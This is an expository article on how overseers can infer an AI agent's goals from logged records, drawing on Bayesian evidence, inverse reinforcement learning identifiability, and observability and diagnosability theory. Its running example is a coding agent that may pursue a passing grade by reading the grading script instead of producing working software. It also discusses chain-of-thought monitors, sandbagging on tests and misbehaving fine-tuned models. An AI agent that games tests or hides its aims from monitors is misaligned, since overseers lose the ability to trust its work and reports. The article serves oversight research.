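# Choosing what to record about an agent so that its goals can be identified

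## What it means to infer a goal from a record

Goal inference means working out what an agent is trying to achieve from evidence about what it did. Economists infer preferences from choices, and psychologists study how people read one another's intentions. Computer science has two traditions. Goal recognition starts from a list of possible goals and finds which one best fits the actions seen so far. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function, a numerical score over outcomes, that the agent's behaviour would maximise.

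The problem has become practical with AI agents, which are language models that run commands, edit files and use websites on someone's behalf. Often nobody watches such an agent while it works. An overseer who later wants to know why it did something then has only the record, meaning everything that software stored about the run. Two agents with quite different aims can leave the same record.

### From a run to a record

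*Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the problem. An agent acts according to a policy, which depends on its goal and gives the probability of each action in each state of the environment. The observer has a finite list of candidate goals that includes the true one, but never sees the state directly. An observation function gives the probability of each possible signal, given the states of the agent and the observer. For a camera, this function depends on where the camera stands. For a software agent, it depends mostly on which commands, files and messages the logging software is configured to write to disk. Each candidate goal, together with the environment and the observation function, therefore predicts a probability distribution over records, and the observer can infer the goal only by comparing these distributions.

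Zhang and colleagues open with an example in which an agent walks across a grid to one of two boxes, and the observer can monitor only one cell. If that cell is on the best path to both boxes, the agent will almost certainly trigger the monitor, but the observer will learn almost nothing from it. A cell on the path to only one box is far more useful, and an untriggered monitor there is evidence that the agent is heading for the other box. They assume that the agent neither knows about the observer nor reacts to it, which is a strong assumption for a capable AI agent.

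The same situation can arise in software, as in this example with invented numbers. A company gives a coding agent a programming task and marks the result with an automatic grading script. The agent wants either working software (hypothesis G1) or a passing grade (G2). The overseer can store the final test result, which is a pass in 90% of runs under either hypothesis. The overseer can also store a log of the files the agent read. The agent opens the grading script in 10% of runs under G1, perhaps to check the expected output format, and in 60% under G2.

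### Bayes' rule and the value of a field

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for changing one's mind. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds of G2 = prior odds of G2 × P(record | G2) / P(record | G1)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. If the record shows that the agent opened the grading script, the ratio is 60/10, or 6. An overseer who started at even odds would move from 1:1 to 6:1, a probability of 86% for G2. If the overseer thought at first that only one agent in twenty was pursuing the grade, the same entry would move the odds from 1:19 to 6:19, a probability of 24%.

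| What the overseer finds | Frequency under G1 | Frequency under G2 | Likelihood ratio | G2, starting from 50% | G2, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% | 5% |
| Tests fail | 10% | 10% | 1 | 50% | 5% |
| Grading script opened | 10% | 60% | 6 | 86% | 24% |
| Grading script not opened | 90% | 40% | 0.44 | 31% | 2% |

So at the lower prior, if an overseer treats opening a grading script as proof of grade-seeking, about three in four of the overseer's accusations will be wrong.

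Bayes' rule applies once the record is available, but someone deciding what to log needs to know beforehand how much a record would reduce uncertainty about the goal on average. Entropy measures this uncertainty in bits, as H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the hypotheses. Two hypotheses at even odds have an entropy of 1 bit, and a 95/5 split has 0.29. Mutual information is the average drop in entropy from seeing the record, H(goal) − H(goal | record). At even odds, the agent opens the grading script in 35% of all runs, and seeing this leaves the overseer with 0.59 bits of uncertainty. In the other 65% of runs, 0.89 bits remain. The average is 0.79, so the file log provides about 0.21 bits of information about the goal, while the test result provides exactly 0.

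This number depends on the prior; at 5%, the same log provides only 0.05 bits. It is also an average, so a single entry can leave the overseer less certain than before. Starting from 5%, an entry showing that the agent opened the grading script raises the entropy from 0.29 to 0.80 bits, because it is evidence against what the overseer was almost sure of.

How much information a field adds also depends on what the overseer already stores. A log of shell commands that shows the agent printing the grading script to the screen might add 0.21 bits by itself, but nothing if a file log already contains the same event. This overlap is most of what makes it difficult to choose fields under a budget.

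### Identifiability, scarce data and weak readers

An overseer may fail to learn the goal for three different reasons, and they call for different remedies.

The deepest problem is that the record could never settle which goal the agent has. Econometricians have the most developed vocabulary for this problem, and *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) surveys it. An unknown quantity is identified if its alternative values imply different distributions of the observable data. Identification concerns what one could learn from unlimited data of the type one has, so it comes before estimation. In Lewbel's historical example, Philip Wright pointed out in 1915 that an apparent upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve, traced out by shifting demand. Similarly, an agent's goal is identifiable if no rival goal would produce the same distribution of records. Neither G1 nor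 G2 is identifiable from test results alone, so a thousand more results would leave a 5% suspicion at 5%.

With the file log, the two goals are identifiable because the agent opens the grading script at different rates under each, 10% and 60%. A single run still leaves the answer uncertain, but only because it is too little data, and more runs fix that. If the agent opens the script in six runs out of ten, even an overseer who initially gave the goal with the 60% rate a probability of 5% ends at 99%, provided that the runs are independent and the agent has the same goal in all of them.

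Identification always requires a model, as Lewbel stresses. Here the model is the pair of figures 10% and 60%, which describe how an agent with each goal would behave. The agent's beliefs also matter, because an agent that wants the grade but thinks it can't reach the grading script will not try to open it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats this as a further identification problem, in which an agent's behaviour only partly determines its world model, its internal picture of how the environment works. Separately, even a complete record of behaviour can leave the agent's rewards ambiguous.

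The remaining failure is that the reader may be unable to extract the information a record contains. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in cipher. By Shannon's definition, the messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt them, but an analyst without the key learns nothing. The paper replaces the ideal predictor in Shannon's definition with the best predictor from a restricted family, limited to those the reader can run. Unlike Shannon's measure, this one can increase when the messages are processed, for example by decrypting them.

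Inference methods can also read plain-text records poorly. In one case in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), the recorded actions broke the rules of the task, and in response the model GPT-OSS gave each of the 21 candidate goals a probability of 1/21. Another model inferred the right goal despite the same violation. Zhang and colleagues compared two inference methods on identical sequences of observations. The method that treated "agent not seen" as evidence did better in every configuration they tried than the one that treated it as missing data.

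Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, distinguish two reasons a reader may infer less from a record than it allows. They study monitors that read the reasoning a model writes before it answers and predict some property of the output, such as whether the code cheats its tests. A monitor may misjudge what output the reasoning leads to, which they call the information gap, or whether a given output has the property, which they call elicitation error. They expect elicitation error to be the larger of the two for current models, which have little ability to hide messages in their reasoning.

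### Three things an overseer can change

The overseer can change what enters the record, as the company does by adding the file log.

The overseer can also learn more without recording anything new, by changing the situation. Suppose the company sets a task whose tests contain a mistake, so that correct software fails. An agent that wants working software will tend to fail the tests or report the mistake, while an agent that wants the grade will tend to write code that fits the mistake. The final test result, which gave 0 bits of information before, now separates the two hypotheses.

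The overseer can also read the same record better, with more computation, a stronger model or a better account of how each kind of agent behaves. Mutual information limits how much this can help. For monitors of reasoning text, Anwar and colleagues prove that the gain in accuracy over seeing the prompt alone is at most √(2I), where I is the mutual information between the reasoning and the property, given the prompt. The actual gain can be smaller than this bound. In the coding example at even odds, the file log raises the share of correct guesses from 50% to 75%. At a 5% prior, the share doesn't change, because G1 remains the better guess whatever the log contains. The log may still be worth keeping, since it can raise a 5% suspicion to 24%, which can justify a closer look when 5% would not.

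### What counts as a goal

The usual working definition comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. This arithmetic therefore doesn't require an inner object called a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns the definition into a measure of how much better one predicts a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a given goal, at whatever level of competence fits best, than by supposing that it chooses at random. A mouse that always turns towards the cheese when it has two ways to go scores 1 bit, and one that does so 80% of the time scores about 0.28. The score measures how far a system pursues a given goal, whereas an overseer choosing between G1 and G2 wants to know which goal it pursues. Low scores still matter to the overseer, because if neither goal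 predicts behaviour much better than chance, finding that one predicts it better than the other is weak evidence that the system pursues that goal.

An agent's competence makes its goals harder to infer. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, estimated what each model could do on subtasks and then checked whether it used those abilities towards the goal it had been given. Most models did not do so fully. Failure to reach a goal is therefore weak evidence against having it, and odd behaviour is weak evidence for having another. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model steer through small mazes, some of which contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken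 moves in those mazes went towards the key. An observer who saw only the moves might suspect that the model had a goal of collecting keys. It seems more likely that the model was distracted by something that looked like part of the task, though the moves alone do not rule out a goal of collecting keys.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. One reason is that any goal has slightly finer versions, and they see no general way to tell which version a system pursues. A mouse, for example, might want this cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. They conclude that such measurements only indicate how well a formal model fits the system. An overseer with a finite list of hypotheses can accept most of this, because the question is then which goal on the list the record best supports. Two goals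 that differ only in ways nobody cares about can share an entry. But if the true goal is missing from the list, even a very good record can't identify it.

### Whether there is a goal to find

A more serious objection is that a language model may have no single stable goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues gave models the same tasks many times and split their errors into bias, which recurs across attempts, and variance, which changes between them. Variance made up a larger share of the errors when the models reasoned and acted for longer. The researchers expect that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, they will mostly fail inconsistently, without pursuing any stable goal.

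That conclusion goes beyond what the experiments show. The main measurements require tasks with a defined right answer, such as science questions and software repairs, and an agent can make scattered errors while its goal stays fixed. Hägele and colleagues also say they would worry about consistent bias coming to dominate where developers have specified the training objective badly. That concern applies to an agent trained on grades when its developers wanted working software.

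A model's answers may also vary because the question is ambiguous or because the model doesn't care which answer it gives. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, wrote 175 questions meant to exclude both explanations, put each to every model 20 times, and had another model sort the answers into incompatible positions. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06 effective positions per question, where 1 would be perfect consistency. Models that researchers had trained further on narrow data to make them misbehave were much less consistent. One of them, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible accounts of itself when asked 20 times who it was. Researchers use such models as stand-ins for AI systems with bad goals, so a method of inferring goals may fail on them because there is little to infer. Graham and colleagues caution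 that a low contradiction score, such as the ordinary models received, does not certify coherence. They cite other work from 2026 in which a model's stated preferences did not predict its behaviour on real tasks.

It may also matter whose goal is being inferred. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a language model learns to simulate many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, goals belong to the character rather than to the network, though they leave open whether the network has any agency of its own. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) likewise attributes stable beliefs and values to personas.

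The practical danger for an overseer is pooling runs in which the agent had different aims. An agent that pursues working software in half its runs and the grade in the other half opens the grading script in 35% of them. An agent with one fixed disposition may open it at the same rate, and the overseer can't distinguish the two by logging more runs if the log records only whether the script was opened. The overseer can distinguish them by also recording whether the agent wrote its own tests, which it does more often when it wants working software. If the aim switches between runs, the agent's own tests will be rarer in the runs where it opened the grading script than in the others, whereas they will be equally common in both if the disposition is fixed and the two behaviours are otherwise unrelated.

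## Why a complete record of behaviour can leave the goal undetermined

Even if an overseer recorded every action an agent ever took and the full state of its surroundings at each step, the record would usually fit infinitely many goals, no matter how long it was. This is the basic finding of inverse reinforcement learning, which studies this limiting case.

Researchers describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities (the chance of each next state after a given action in a given state). The agent's goal is represented by a reward function r(s, a), which gives the reward for taking action a in state s. The agent tries to maximise its total reward over time, but later rewards count for less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The observer knows every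 part of this model except the reward function.

An agent that always takes the best action reveals very little about its goal. A reward of zero everywhere makes all actions equally good, so it fits any record. An agent whose choices are partly random reveals more, because how often it takes the worse option shows how much worse that option is for it. Much of the theory therefore assumes an entropy-regularised agent, which maximises its reward plus a bonus, weighted by λ, for varying its choices. Such an agent takes every action sometimes, and better actions more often.

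### The rewards that fit a policy

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards fit the behaviour of such an agent. Let V(s) be the value of a state, meaning the most the agent can expect to collect from there onwards, with the bonus for variety included. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

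Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

The agent takes each action with a probability that grows exponentially with this number:

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ)

Taking logarithms, substituting for Q and rearranging gives the reward:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

From a long enough record, an observer can work out the policy π and the transition probabilities by counting. The record gives no direct evidence about V, and Cao and colleagues prove that any V is consistent with it. If one assigns an arbitrary value to each state and computes r from the formula, an agent with that reward will have those values and follow exactly the policy π.

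Even a fully known policy can leave the reward undetermined, because the reward has more unknowns. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that behaviour depends only on differences in value between the actions available in a state, so raising all their values equally doesn't change it.

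Economists reached the same result separately. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces it to 2002 work by Magnac and Thesmar, and states that the ambiguity remains "regardless of how rich the data is". *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite lists of states and actions to much more general spaces. As in the finite case, the reward can also take any value in situations that the agent never reaches.

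### An example with two rooms

An agent moves between two rooms, A and B, by pressing buttons. "Stay" keeps it where it is and "switch" takes it to the other room. Let λ = 1 and γ = 0.5. Over a very long record, the agent presses "switch" in 80% of its steps in room A and "stay" in 80% of its steps in room B, so it seems to like B. The table applies the formula to three choices of V.

| Room and button | Frequency | Button reward: V(A) = 0, V(B) = 0 | Room reward: V(A) = 0, V(B) = 2.77 | Toll reward: V(A) = 4, V(B) = 0 |
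|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 20% | −1.61 | −1.61 | 0.39 |
| A, switch | 80% | −0.22 | −1.61 | 3.78 |
| B, stay | 80% | −0.22 | 1.16 | −0.22 |
| B, switch | 20% | −1.61 | 1.16 | −3.61 |

For instance, the toll reward for staying in A is log 0.2 + 4 − 0.5 × 4, or 0.39.

The button reward favours pressing whichever button normally leads to B. The room reward favours being in B, regardless of which button the agent presses. The toll reward is higher in A than in B whichever button the agent presses, but the agent still leaves A because leaving gives it an immediate reward of 3.78. It seldom goes back because returning carries a penalty of 3.61. All three agents would produce the same record, however long the observation lasted.

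### What a second environment adds

Suppose we now disconnect the "switch" button, so that pressing it leaves the agent where it is, and the agent knows this. Both buttons then lead to the same future, so the choice between them depends only on the immediate reward. In room A, the agent with the button reward still presses "switch" 80% of the time, but the agent with the room reward presses it 50% of the time and the one with the toll reward 97%. Other choices of V give other figures, such as 3% when V(A) = 0 and V(B) = 10.

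The observer can therefore infer the reward from the agent's choices. In room A, the log-odds of pressing the dead button are 1.39 − 0.5 × (V(B) − V(A)). If the agent presses it half the time, V(B) − V(A) must be 2.77, which gives the room reward up to a constant that could be added to every entry without affecting behaviour. The choices in room B provide a check, because they must give the same answer. If they don't, no single reward fits both records, and the agent's goal may have changed between them.

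Cao and colleagues prove in general that a reward can be identified up to a constant by observing behaviour under it in two environments that differ enough. Observing behaviour under two discount factors can also identify the reward. In the two rooms, an agent that cared only about the next reward (γ = 0) would give the same 80%, 50% and 97% with the switch still working.

"Differ enough" has an exact meaning, which Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned into a test that one can run on a computer. The unknowns are the values of all the states in each of the two environments, 2|S| numbers in total, where |S| is the number of states. Because the reward is the same in both, every combination of state and action gives one linear equation linking these unknowns. For each action a, let T¹ₐ and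 T²ₐ be the matrices of transition probabilities in the two environments, and I the identity matrix. Stack the blocks

( I − γ₁T¹ₐ   I − γ₂T²ₐ )

for all the actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the resulting matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, which means that the equations pin down everything but the constant. For the two rooms, the required rank is 3. The working and the disconnected switch together reach it. Two records from the unchanged rooms have rank 2, however long they are.

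Passing the test may not be enough in practice. Suppose the switch fails only 5% of the time. The rank is again 3, but the agent with the room reward now presses "switch" in room A 79.4% of the time, compared with 80% for the agent with the button reward. An observer would need roughly 20,000 recorded choices to detect that difference at two standard errors, whereas about ten are enough when the switch is dead. Cao and colleagues point out that, in general, the equations must be well conditioned so that small errors in the estimated policy don't become large errors in the reward. Rolland and colleagues add a safety margin to their test for when the observer has only estimated the transition probabilities.

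In simulations, the test gave a rank of 35, as the theorem requires, for all 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions. In a simulated grid of 100 squares, changing how often the agent's moves went astray, from 40% to 20%, was enough to recover the reward.

Some rewards cannot be identified from any number of environments. Rolland and colleagues prove this for problems with an exogenous variable, one that the agent's actions don't affect, such as the weather or a stock market. An agent might value sunny days, but if nothing it does affects the weather, an observer can't learn this from its behaviour. In their model of a firm deciding how much to invest, with random shocks to its productivity, the rank was 552, but identification needed 799. The observer could still predict the firm's behaviour under much larger shocks, because every reward that fitted the first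 two environments gave the same policy in the third. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, capital and investment), the observer could recover the weights exactly. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also narrows the set of possible rewards through prior assumptions, about sparsity and rank.

### Choosing the environments

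Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that an experimenter who can change the environment's dynamics at will can determine an agent's reward, except for differences of units such as adding a constant to the reward or doubling it. They treat those differences as matters of representation. The result assumes that the agent always acts optimally and that its reward depends only on the state.

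The method begins by having the agent choose between pairs of states. Each round halves the list of candidates for the best state, and a similar series finds the worst. In every remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to the best or the worst state. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, which places that state on a scale from worst to best. One environment can present this choice in all the states at once, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 1,000 states and a precision of 1%, about 27 environments would be enough.

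Nobody can change a real agent's environment so freely, so Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can only put up walls in a maze. In one example, the agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. It might care only about x, or it might also like a square y that lies on some of those paths. Moving the walls shows that it does like y, and another maze shows that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

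They propose a greedy rule for choosing among the available mazes. At each step, the experimenter picks the maze guaranteed to eliminate the most candidate rewards and observes the agent in it. They prove that this rule needs only a logarithmic factor more mazes than the best possible strategy. Their simulations used a grid of 100 squares, with one worth 10 points, five worth 1 point each and the rest worth nothing. The best single-maze method they found still misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5 points.

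### Which ambiguities matter

An overseer seldom needs to know the exact reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call a reward partially identifiable when the data narrows it down to a set of candidates, and ask whether the differences between those candidates matter for the intended use. The ambiguity is harmless if the overseer would reach the same conclusion whichever candidate was correct.

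If the reward can depend on where an action leads as well as on the action itself, two agents can have different rewards in a way that the table of the two rooms doesn't show. One agent might receive 1.39 for each step that ends in B, and the other 2.77 for each step that begins there. These are almost the same goal. The first agent's reward comes one step earlier, so with a discount factor of 0.5 it needs to be only half as large to have the same value. The two rewards differ by potential shaping, and an overseer can ignore the difference because no change to the rooms or the buttons will make the two agents behave differently.

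The difference between liking to arrive in B and liking to press the button that leads there is more serious. While the switch works, pressing the button and arriving in B always go together. When the switch is dead, the agent that likes pressing the button still presses it 80% of the time, while the agent that wants to arrive in B presses it half the time. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever an action has different consequences in a new environment, the old record may place no constraint on the action's expected reward there. A complete record from one environment can therefore predict the agent perfectly in that environment and be useless for predicting it in another. The theorem assumes that rewards can depend on an action's outcome, which Cao and colleagues rule out. The broader assumption seems right for an overseer worried that an agent cares about the passing grade and not the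 software.

Skalse and colleagues compare behaviour, as evidence about the reward, with judgements about which of two short stretches of behaviour earns more reward. If these judgements contain errors, and errors are likelier when the two stretches are close in value, then unlimited data determines the reward for everything that can actually happen. Error-free judgements would reveal less, because they show only which stretch is better, not by how much. An agent that answered such questions honestly would therefore reveal far more about its reward than its actions do, though honesty is a large assumption when the agent's goal is in doubt. Combining two kinds of data also helps if each rules out rewards that the other allows. Most of the sources they studied have similar ambiguities as long as the environment stays fixed, so they suggest gathering data from several environments.

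Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ask how much harm could result when several rewards fit the same data. They take all the rewards that fit and look for the decision whose worst-case loss across them is smallest. If even that loss is too large, the data is insufficient for the decision, and the observer must collect more or accept a weaker guarantee. This approach is useful to an overseer because the same log of an agent's behaviour may be good enough for deciding whether to let it edit test files but much too weak for deciding whether to give it access to a payment system.

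### When the model of the agent is wrong

So far the observer has known exactly how the agent turns its reward into actions. Suppose instead that the agent in the two rooms wants to be in A but wrongly believes that "switch" keeps it in place and "stay" moves it. It will press "switch" in A and "stay" in B, producing the record in the table. An observer who assumes that the agent's beliefs are correct will conclude that it likes B. An agent with only two rooms would soon notice this mistake, but a software agent may never find out that a folder it emptied held the only copy of something.

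Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that every model of behaviour will be wrong to some extent, and that the important question is whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They cite experiments by Chan and co-workers in 2021, in which wrong models led to large errors, though the errors shrank as the models improved. They also cite work that found that misjudging which options the agent was choosing between can be catastrophic for the inference.

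The standard model of discounting, which is exponential, is known to fit people badly. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of an agent deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the results 30. The agent discounts hyperbolically, dividing a reward t steps away by 1 + t. At the outset, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the agent buys the membership. Exercising is then worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it goes home. An observer who assumes exponential discounting has to explain why the agent bought a membership it didn't use, and may decide that it enjoys owning memberships. Correcting the model doesn't fully solve the problem. Skalse and Abate prove that, for agents with this kind of discounting, behaviour generally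 doesn't reveal enough about the reward to work out which policy would be best for them.

### Separating goals from irrationality

An observer can't separate an agent's goal from its way of reasoning using behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split an agent into a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into a policy, including any biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy. For any policy and any reward, some planner would produce that policy from that reward, so without assumptions about the planner, even a complete record of behaviour rules out no reward.

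Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help if the planner is unknown, because the observer can explain whatever the agent does in a new environment by adjusting the planner without changing the reward. Cao and colleagues use additional environments to resolve other ambiguities, but their theorems assume the planner is known.

When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward, and find that absurd explanations do very well by this standard. One gives the agent no goal and a planner that carries out the observed policy. Another gives it a reward for following the observed policy and a planner that greedily maximises that reward. Both need little more code than the policy itself. A third reverses both the reward and the planner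 of the sensible explanation, so that the agent wants the opposite of what it seems to want and always chooses what is worst for itself. In the two rooms, this agent hates B, and its program is about as long as that of an agent that likes B and pursues it competently.

The weaker part of the argument is the claim that a preference for simplicity would actually lead the observer astray. This requires the sensible explanation to be more complex than the absurd ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer as a conjecture, supported by the complexity of human biases and by people's long failure to find a simple theory of them. One can object that the sensible explanation may be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. Reasoning like theirs would also seem to count against physics, where "these events simply happen" is always available as an alternative to laws and starting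 conditions. This is a good objection, but it does not rule out the double reversal. Simplicity could favour the sensible account over its mirror image only by the length of two minus signs, and that length depends on the programming language.

People infer one another's goals all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that, given a few such assumptions, enough data could supply the rest. They mention one attempt that starts with a planner that is rational apart from random errors, then adjusts it to fit an agent with systematic biases. Skalse and Abate say that learning planners from data in this way has run into significant practical difficulties.

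An overseer of an AI agent can get some of these assumptions from separate tests. Measurements of ability on subtasks, like those of Everitt and colleagues, would limit how incompetent a planner the overseer needs to consider. The overseer can also use evidence from a model's activations, which the theorem doesn't cover because it concerns only behaviour. However, the ability measurements assume that the agent tries equally hard in tests and in real work, which may be false. If an agent does badly at a task, it may be unable to do it or may not want to. Overseers could really face this version of the Armstrong–Mindermann problem, whereas they can ignore the possibility that an agent hates room B and goes there through perfect incompetence.

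### What follows for logging

More runs from the same environment only improve the overseer's estimate of the agent's policy, which doesn't help identify the goal when two goals lead to the same policy. Suppose that the company with the coding agent hides the grading script and writes tests that pass exactly when the software works. An agent that wants working software and an equally able one that wants the grade might then issue the same commands in every task. The company could log every keystroke of a hundred thousand tasks without learning which agent it has. A test with a mistake that the agent can discover can make the two agents behave differently, as the disconnected switch does in the two rooms.

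Ordinary work may already provide some of this variation. Rolland and colleagues note that one agent in a changing environment can replace several agents in different ones, provided that it adapts to the changes and its reward stays the same. But the calculation needs the transition probabilities of each environment, so the overseer must know what differed between runs and what the agent could have expected its actions to do. For a coding agent, that means storing the tests as they were at the time, the agent's permissions and tools, any limits on time or money, and what it was told about all of these. If a test was wrong in March and someone corrected it in April, a log with only the agent's commands and the current tests isn't enough to compare how the agent behaved under each version.

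## When a partial record is enough: observability, diagnosability and opacity

A record that leaves out most of what an agent does can still be enough to identify its goal, as long as the goal affects something in the record. Control theory covers this kind of problem with the concept of observability, which Rudolf Kalman introduced in 1960. A system is observable if one can work out its complete internal state from its outputs. The theory applies to goals if one treats the goal as a hidden, unchanging part of the state. *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (Villaverde, 2018) treats the unknown constants in biological models this way, so that identifying a constant becomes a special case of observing a state. The observer still needs a model of how the system behaves.

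### Kalman's rank test

Suppose that an agent moves along a line towards a fixed goal g, covering a fraction k of the remaining distance at each step. If x is its position now, its next position is

x′ = x + k(g − x)

The state consists of two numbers, x and g. Each step multiplies the state by a matrix A with rows (1 − k, k) and (0, 1), where the second row keeps g constant. The observer records a weighted sum of the two numbers, with the weights in a row C. The first three records are C, CA and CA² times the initial state, and later records continue the pattern, so each record gives one linear equation in the initial x and g. Kalman's test stacks the rows C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ into an observability matrix, where n is the number of unknowns in the state. The observer can recover the whole state if and only if this matrix has rank n, meaning its rows give n independent equations. Later records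 can't raise the rank, because their rows are linear combinations of the first n.

If the observer records the position, C is (1, 0) and CA is (1 − k, k). These rows are independent whenever k is not zero, so the rank is 2 and the observer can identify g from the record. With k = 0.25, an agent that moves from 0 to 5 has covered a quarter of the distance to its goal, which must therefore be at 20. If k is zero, the agent never moves, and its goal has no effect on the record.

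Now suppose the observer stores only the change in position at each step, as a log might store the differences between versions of a file but not the file. Then C is (−k, k), and CA is the same row multiplied by 1 − k, so the rank is 1. The observer can work out from the changes (5, 3.75, 2.81 and so on) that the agent started 20 units from its goal. But an agent going from 0 to 20 leaves the same record as one going from 100 to 120, however long the observer watches.

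The observer may need only the distance to the goal. *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks* (Montanari, Duan and colleagues, 2022) uses a test for whether a chosen part of the state can be recovered. The wanted quantity is written as a row of weights and added to the observability matrix. If the rank stays the same, the record determines that quantity. Adding the row for the distance, (−1, 1), leaves the rank at 1, but the row for the goal, (0, 1), raises it to 2. *Framing local structural identifiability and observability in terms of parameter-state symmetries* (2026) likewise notes that combinations of unknowns may be identifiable when the individual unknowns are not.

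The observer needs to store the position only once to recover g. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) notes more generally that knowing the initial conditions often restores identifiability. For a software agent, the equivalent might be one copy of the project from before the agent's first edit, which takes little storage compared with a copy after every edit.

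The observer may not know k either, but can usually work it out, because each change is 1 − k times the previous one. Here 3.75/5 = 0.75, so k = 0.25. This doesn't work if the agent stays still, because it may have reached its goal or may have no tendency to move.

Villaverde describes a more realistic case, a model of how the body uses insulin to control blood glucose. Suppose a researcher measures glucose and the mass of the cells that make insulin. If insulin were half as effective but the cells secreted it twice as fast, both measurements would follow the same curves. The data therefore determine only the product of the constants for effectiveness and secretion, and the insulin level stays unknown. To find each constant separately, the researcher has to measure something else or learn one of them from another source.

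Passing the rank test doesn't guarantee a good estimate, as with the switch that rarely fails in the two-room example. If k is 0.001, a one-centimetre error in measuring the agent's first change in position becomes a ten-metre error in g.

For large systems, Montanari and colleagues replace the rank test with a graph that has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences. Suppose each sensor reads one variable and the graph meets a further technical condition. The sensors are then sufficient for almost all numerical values of the model's parameters if every target variable has a path of arrows to a sensor. To identify a goal, the observer must therefore put a sensor somewhere downstream of it. Finding the smallest sufficient set of sensors is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, but a simple greedy algorithm finds a set close to the smallest.

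### Opposite demands on the same log

A software log usually lists events instead of positions, so a finite automaton is a more natural model. It has a finite set of states, and each state has a list of the events that can happen there and the states they lead to. The observation function divides the event types into those the log records and those it doesn't. The record of a run is its sequence of events with the unrecorded ones erased.

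Diagnosability requires that whenever a hidden fact is true, the record proves it within a bounded number of steps, while opacity requires that the record never proves it. An overseer might want both from the same log, so that the agent's goal is diagnosable to the overseer and a customer's medical history is opaque to anyone who reads the log.

Bollig (2026) illustrates diagnosability in *Runtime Verification* with four small systems. In each, the signal p normally appears at every step, and one hidden error may occur.

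- In the first, the signal changes to r for good two steps after the error, so the observer soon knows.
- The second goes on showing p after the error, so the observer never finds out.
- In the third, the step with the error shows nothing, and p then resumes. The observer can detect this error only by counting steps.
- In the fourth, the signal changes to r eventually, but the delay has no upper limit. Bollig counts this system as diagnosable, though it fails the bounded definition.

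In the third system, if the logging software omits the blank step, the record looks the same as one without an error. But if the software numbers its entries, a gap in the numbering reveals the error. An overseer can therefore learn from an event whose content the log doesn't store, as long as the log shows that something happened.

Many systems are neither diagnosable nor opaque, because some runs reveal the hidden fact and others don't. Opacity prevents an observer from confirming the hidden fact, but not always from ruling it out. For example, if a log is opaque with respect to grade-seeking, the overseer can never be certain that an agent wants the grade, but may sometimes be certain that it doesn't.

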